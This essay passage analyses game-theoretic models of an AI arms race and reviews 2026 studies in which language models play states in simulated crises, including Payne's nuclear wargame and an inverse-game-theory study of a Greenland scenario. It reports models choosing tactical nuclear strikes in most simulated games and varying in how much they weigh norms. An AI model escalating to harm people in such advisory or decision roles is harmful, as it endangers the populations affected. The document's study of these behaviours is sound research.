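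This omission changes the recommendation, because anarchy exists between states but not between companies in the same state. The US government can impose liability, require tests or withhold a licence, and American companies can't ignore it the way China could. Some of these measures would make the work safer without stopping it, an option Roussel and colleagues list as a possible extension of their model. The government can therefore reduce the danger from its own side without China's agreement, though the measures may slow American companies down.

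Firms also want different things. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple among the expected guests at Xi's state dinner in September. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China, but those sales would strengthen OpenAI's Chinese competitors. The American government is divided too. An economist quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) said that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration for the latest chip restrictions. If so, Beijing may treat a new restriction as the work of one faction rather than as evidence of what the United States wants.

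In the same collection as Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Incentives for companies to join would include access to government contracts and valuable markets. Vaynman and Volpe prefer this to a conventional treaty because they think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often identical and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see too many secrets.

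Katzke and Futerman apply earlier work by the same two scholars and reach a more hopeful conclusion, because they want to restrict only the largest projects. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and to be separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeds. They concede that inspection would get harder if developers could split the work among many sites or needed far fewer chips. Dodge and Hochberg think inspection is nearly impossible anyway, because nobody can tell by looking at processors whether someone is using them to draft a legal brief or prepare a cyberattack.

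Their objection also counts against their own policy. To keep chips out of China, the United States has to know where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe how smugglers and cloud services get around the current controls. If American officials could track chips well enough to enforce a strict embargo, they would have much of what they need to check a limit on very large projects. If they can't, some chips will get past the embargo too.

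An agreement may not need very good inspection. The hardest case is when *d* is below 1 and B is tempted to cheat. Let *v* be the chance that A discovers a secret project early enough to race as well, and let *e* be zero. Cheating brings B 4 − *d* if A misses it and 2 − *d* if A finds it in time, or 4 − *d* − 2*v* on average. B does at least as well by keeping the agreement if *v* is at least (1 − *d*)/2. This threshold is 50 per cent when there is no shared danger and 25 per cent when *d* is 0.5. When *d* is above 1, B has no reason to cheat unless it expects A to, and inspection serves mainly to reassure both sides.

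The difficulty lies in the words "early enough". If a secret project could win within three months, inspectors who visit twice a year would usually find it too late. Whether *v* is closer to 10 or 60 per cent depends on how long such a project would take, how much electricity it would draw and how many sites could share the work. Chip engineers, data centre operators and intelligence analysts each know part of the answer, so an analyst should ask them before telling a government that it has to race.

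## Simulating the game with language models

In the models of the AI race, states compete for AI. Researchers have also begun to use AI as a player. They describe a crisis to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and ask it to act for one of the states. They then observe its choices instead of deducing them, and some researchers read the results as evidence for realism.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three language models against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

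On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 steps adapted from Herman Kahn's "ladder" of escalation. The steps run from complete surrender (−95) through a return to the starting line (0) and a tactical nuclear strike (450) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), though the players saw only the descriptions, not the numbers. Whoever chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

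Three of the seven scenarios were open-ended. One was a test of an alliance, and two were contests between a rising and a declining power. The other four scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the player with more territory at the deadline won.

| Player | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
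| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79 per cent |

(The wins and losses leave out games that a language model played against itself.)

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or all but one. In 76 per cent, a player threatened a strategic strike. No player chose any of the eight steps below zero, so none made even a symbolic concession. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. The median of the highest step it reached was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline.

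### Restraint and the scoring rule

Payne interprets GPT-5.2's four defeats in open-ended games through realism. Carr had accused liberals of assuming that others would return their restraint and good faith, and Payne thinks GPT-5.2 made the same mistake. Payne also cites Waltz on anarchy and reads Mearsheimer as predicting that rivals who pursue relative gains will exploit a state that holds back. Payne writes that GPT-5.2's record "confirms this prediction".

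The scoring makes this much less impressive. Reduced to two options, with *g* for the territory that changes hands, it looks like this:

| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −*g*, *g* |
| **A escalates** | *g*, −*g* | 0, 0 |

Payne compares the design to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but this table is zero-sum. In the arming game, both states prefer joint restraint (3) to joint arming (2). Here neither outcome moves the border, so players gain nothing from joint restraint. The arming game would become zero-sum too if each state cared only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, which is an extreme form of Grieco's concern for relative gains. The full rules add some shared losses, since heavy fighting wears down both sides' forces and the game ends if both choose all-out war. But the rules also ensure that a player loses territory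 if it holds back while its rival escalates, which may not be true of real states.

The rules didn't force the rivals to escalate, so their escalation is a finding, but the prompts strongly encouraged it. Players in the alliance scenario read that backing down would look like weakness and lose them allies. Payne reports that players talked about closing windows of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power, but in one of the quoted passages, Claude cites the scenario's own statement that the opportunity might not return.

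GPT-5.2 also may not have been trying to win by this measure. Payne assumed that players would pursue their state's security, perhaps with territory as a proxy, but notes that the code didn't make this explicit. In one game GPT-5.2 gave its objective as recovering lost ground while avoiding actual nuclear use. Payne suspects that its training had taught it to value de-escalation for its own sake. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude's game against itself ended within seven turns and included nuclear strikes. Scoring the games by how much of each country was left would reverse the ranking of those two pairs.

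Realists can fairly answer that GPT-5.2's restraint didn't prevent nuclear war when it played against other models. Its game against itself was the only one of the 21 without a nuclear strike, so all four of its defeats in open-ended games included one. A security seeker facing a greedy state also does badly in the arming game. But that result follows from the payoffs and was known before any language model played.

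A smaller exercise suggests how much the objective matters. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers whose AI players set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. They also mention a rival explanation, that language models learn from a literature full of coercion and deterrence.

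Payne's results count against structural realism as well. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost its open-ended games because its opponents didn't expect it to use the weapons. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns, while the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 in the same position stayed calm for 40. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) emphasises that willingness to escalate often mattered more than raw capability. A structural realist may object that language models aren't states, so nothing about Waltz's theory follows from their behaviour. I think that is right, but then GPT-5.2's defeats can't confirm Mearsheimer's theory either.

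### Changing one condition at a time

Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) stays much closer to the arming game. Each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the prompt ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the arming game, without giving numerical payoffs. The game ends when an agent attacks or after ten periods. Four language models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) each played four versions of the game 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

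| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown to them | 65 per cent | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3 per cent | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100 per cent | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5 per cent | 0.03 |

The rise with three agents fits Waltz's view that a world of two great powers is more stable. But some of it comes simply from having one more agent that might attack. If every agent had the same independent chance of attacking, and two agents produced war 65 per cent of the time, three would produce it 79 per cent of the time even if none became more afraid. The language models varied considerably in how likely they were to attack, which makes this effect smaller than the calculation implies, and their private reasoning did focus more on vulnerability and striking first.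 So the extra agent probably changed behaviour, though by less than the table suggests.

The 100 per cent result follows almost directly from the ranking. No periods follow the tenth, so attacking then is better whatever the other agent does, and rational agents will be at war by that point at the latest. Chupilkin explains the early wars by backward induction, in which each agent reasons back from the last period to the first. But suppose payoffs add up over time and have the arming game's values. In the ninth period, an agent that expects both sides to attack in the tenth then gets 3 + 2 = 5 if both wait, and only 4 if it attacks a peaceful rival at once. That makes the ninth period a Stag Hunt, and two trusting agents could have kept the peace until the last period. The simulated agents kept it for 1.7 periods on average. Whether that was irrational depends on how the payoffs add up, which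 a ranking doesn't specify.

Realists have a harder time explaining why war became much less common when agents could exchange messages, since a promise binds nobody and changes no payoff. But as in the repeated arming game, continued peace can be an equilibrium, and talking may help agents settle on it. The wars that remained were disproportionately one-sided, so some agents that held back were still attacked. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results carry over to states but offers the method as a way to probe theories and generate hypotheses.

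### Working back from choices to payoffs

Chupilkin gave all the players the same ranking, but players can bring their own objectives to a game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 490 scenarios written as Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as two rivals deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative option 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Defecting gives a higher payoff in every scenario, so Claude can't have been maximising the payoffs in the text.

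Comparing a model's choices across games hints at what it was maximising. As in the earlier compassion calculation, a player that adds more than half of its rival's payoff to its own always restrains itself in the arming game. In the Stag Hunt, it still prefers to arm if it expects its rival to arm, unless it adds the whole payoff. Claude 4.5 Opus fits this pattern, because it cooperated in only 70 per cent of the Stag Hunts. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 85 per cent of the Stag Hunts, which looks more like a player that cares little about its rival's payoff but trusts the rival.

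Inverse game theory does this systematically. An ordinary game starts from payoffs and predicts choices, while an inverse one starts from choices and estimates the payoffs that would best explain them. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, applied it to the American attempt to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Eight language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing each time among eight actions such as a bilateral offer, economic pressure, military posturing or an appeal to an institution. Adl and Williams assumed that an action's value to the player is

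u = αx + βκy − γ|x − y| − δn − ηb

Here x is what the action brings the player and y what it brings the other side. κ is 1 if the other side's last move was cooperative, −1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was neutral. The last two terms record whether the action violates a norm (n) and whether it breaks an earlier commitment (b). The weights are what the method estimates:

- α is material self-interest, including strategic gains.
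- β is reciprocity, the wish to reward cooperation and punish hostility.
- γ is dislike of unequal results, whichever side is ahead.
- δ is respect for norms, such as Greenland's right to decide its own future.
- η is the wish to stay consistent with earlier commitments.

The method assumes that players usually, but not always, choose the more valuable action. Specifically, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies equals the difference in their values. Suppose that an offer brings a player 0.2, an appeal 0.1 and pressure 0.5, that only pressure violates a norm, and that the other terms don't matter. Suppose also that for every 60 offers, the player makes 40 appeals and applies pressure 15 times. An offer brings 0.1 more than an appeal, so 0.1α = ln(60/40) = 0.41, and α is about 4.1. Pressure brings 0.3 more than an offer, but the player uses it a quarter as often.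 So 0.3α − δ = ln(15/60) = −1.39, and δ, which measures the player's restraint, is about 2.6.

That value of δ depends on the gains the researcher assigned. If pressure brings a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same choices imply a δ of about 3.8, and the player appears to respect norms much more. Adl and Williams set the gains and norm violations for all eight actions themselves, so some of the payoffs are still assumptions.

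Four of their eight sets of estimates show the range:

| Language model | α | β | γ | δ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 |

Kimi chose escalatory actions most often, 31.7 per cent of the time, and Claude least often, 8.4 per cent. But Claude's weight on material gain, α, is about twice Kimi's, so an analyst who modelled the players with α alone, as the realist matrix does, would have expected Claude to be the more aggressive of the two. The difference in δ is consistent with Kimi being more aggressive.

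The exact sizes of the estimated weights can't be trusted much. When Adl and Williams tested the method on artificial players whose weights they knew, the estimates were off by 56 to 106 per cent of the range of true values. They therefore rely on the weights' signs and rankings, but a sign can also mislead. Kimi's negative δ would mean that it places a positive value on breaking norms, but it may only show that the assigned gains were wrong. The weights also failed a test within the study. In theory, players should cooperate if 3β + 4γ is greater than α. All eight language models meet this condition, and Kimi, which escalates the most, meets it by the widest margin.

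Adl and Williams also planned to compare prompts in English, Danish and Mandarin, because each language might carry its own assumptions about power. The study can't show whether it does, because their check of the records did not confirm any Danish or Mandarin game as real play by a language model. Of 1,043 such games, 843 looked like the output of a mock program used in place of the language models, and the other 200 were uncertain. The same problem undermines the result that the United States acquired Greenland without coercion in 58 games, because 49 of them were supposedly in Danish or Mandarin. The English results are more reliable, but the estimates appear to include 317 games that the check labelled as mock, since the number of choices behind them matches the full set of 2,572 English games.

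In the English games, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 per cent to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt instead discussed international law and self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent, almost the same as with neither prompt. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercion, but they tested the two prompts separately. To test for an offset, they would have to compare a prompt containing both the threat and the legal language with one containing only the threat.

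### Whose objectives are these?

Jervis complained that modellers assume preferences without investigating them, and this method is a way to investigate them. It also provides far more data than one leader's few crises, since Adl and Williams had about 9,000 or more choices for each language model.

But a realist matrix needs the payoffs of a particular state. The published weights combine a language model's choices in all six roles, so Kimi's δ mixes how it played the United States, Greenland, Russia and the other roles. The researchers could estimate each role separately, which would help, but they would still be measuring what a language model does when prompted to play Denmark. The coercion prompt shows how much a few sentences can change its choices. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated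 crisis between the United States and China. Green could check his role-players' decisions against what the real parties had done, but there has been no real Greenland war or nuclear exchange to compare with these games.

The weights matter more directly if a government takes advice from the language model itself. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI in intelligence analysis and decision support. An official who relies on such a system should want to know whether it gives norms little weight, or whether a deadline changes its advice as much as it changed GPT-5.2's play. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames are currently useful for this kind of stress test, but that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin also worries that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what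 then happens. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules, but those rules build in the value of escalation.

Simulations can also reveal something about moral limits, at least those of the players. GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons behaved like a preference that could be outweighed, since it gave way when a deadline raised the stakes. The model never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and reached it only twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. It may have been following a rule against all-out war, or it may have had a strong preference against it that no scenario was severe enough to outweigh.

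Those accidents were also the only way anyone in Payne's states could depart from the leader's decision. Their probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. In a real crisis, the probability would depend on missile crews, communications and standing orders, which few outsiders know well. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about these things, but mostly on what people were free to publish. An analyst could interview people who have worked in the ministry or command, add what they say to the prompt, and run the games with and without it. If the players behave differently, the forecast depends on the interviews, and the analyst has to find out whether the people interviewed were right.
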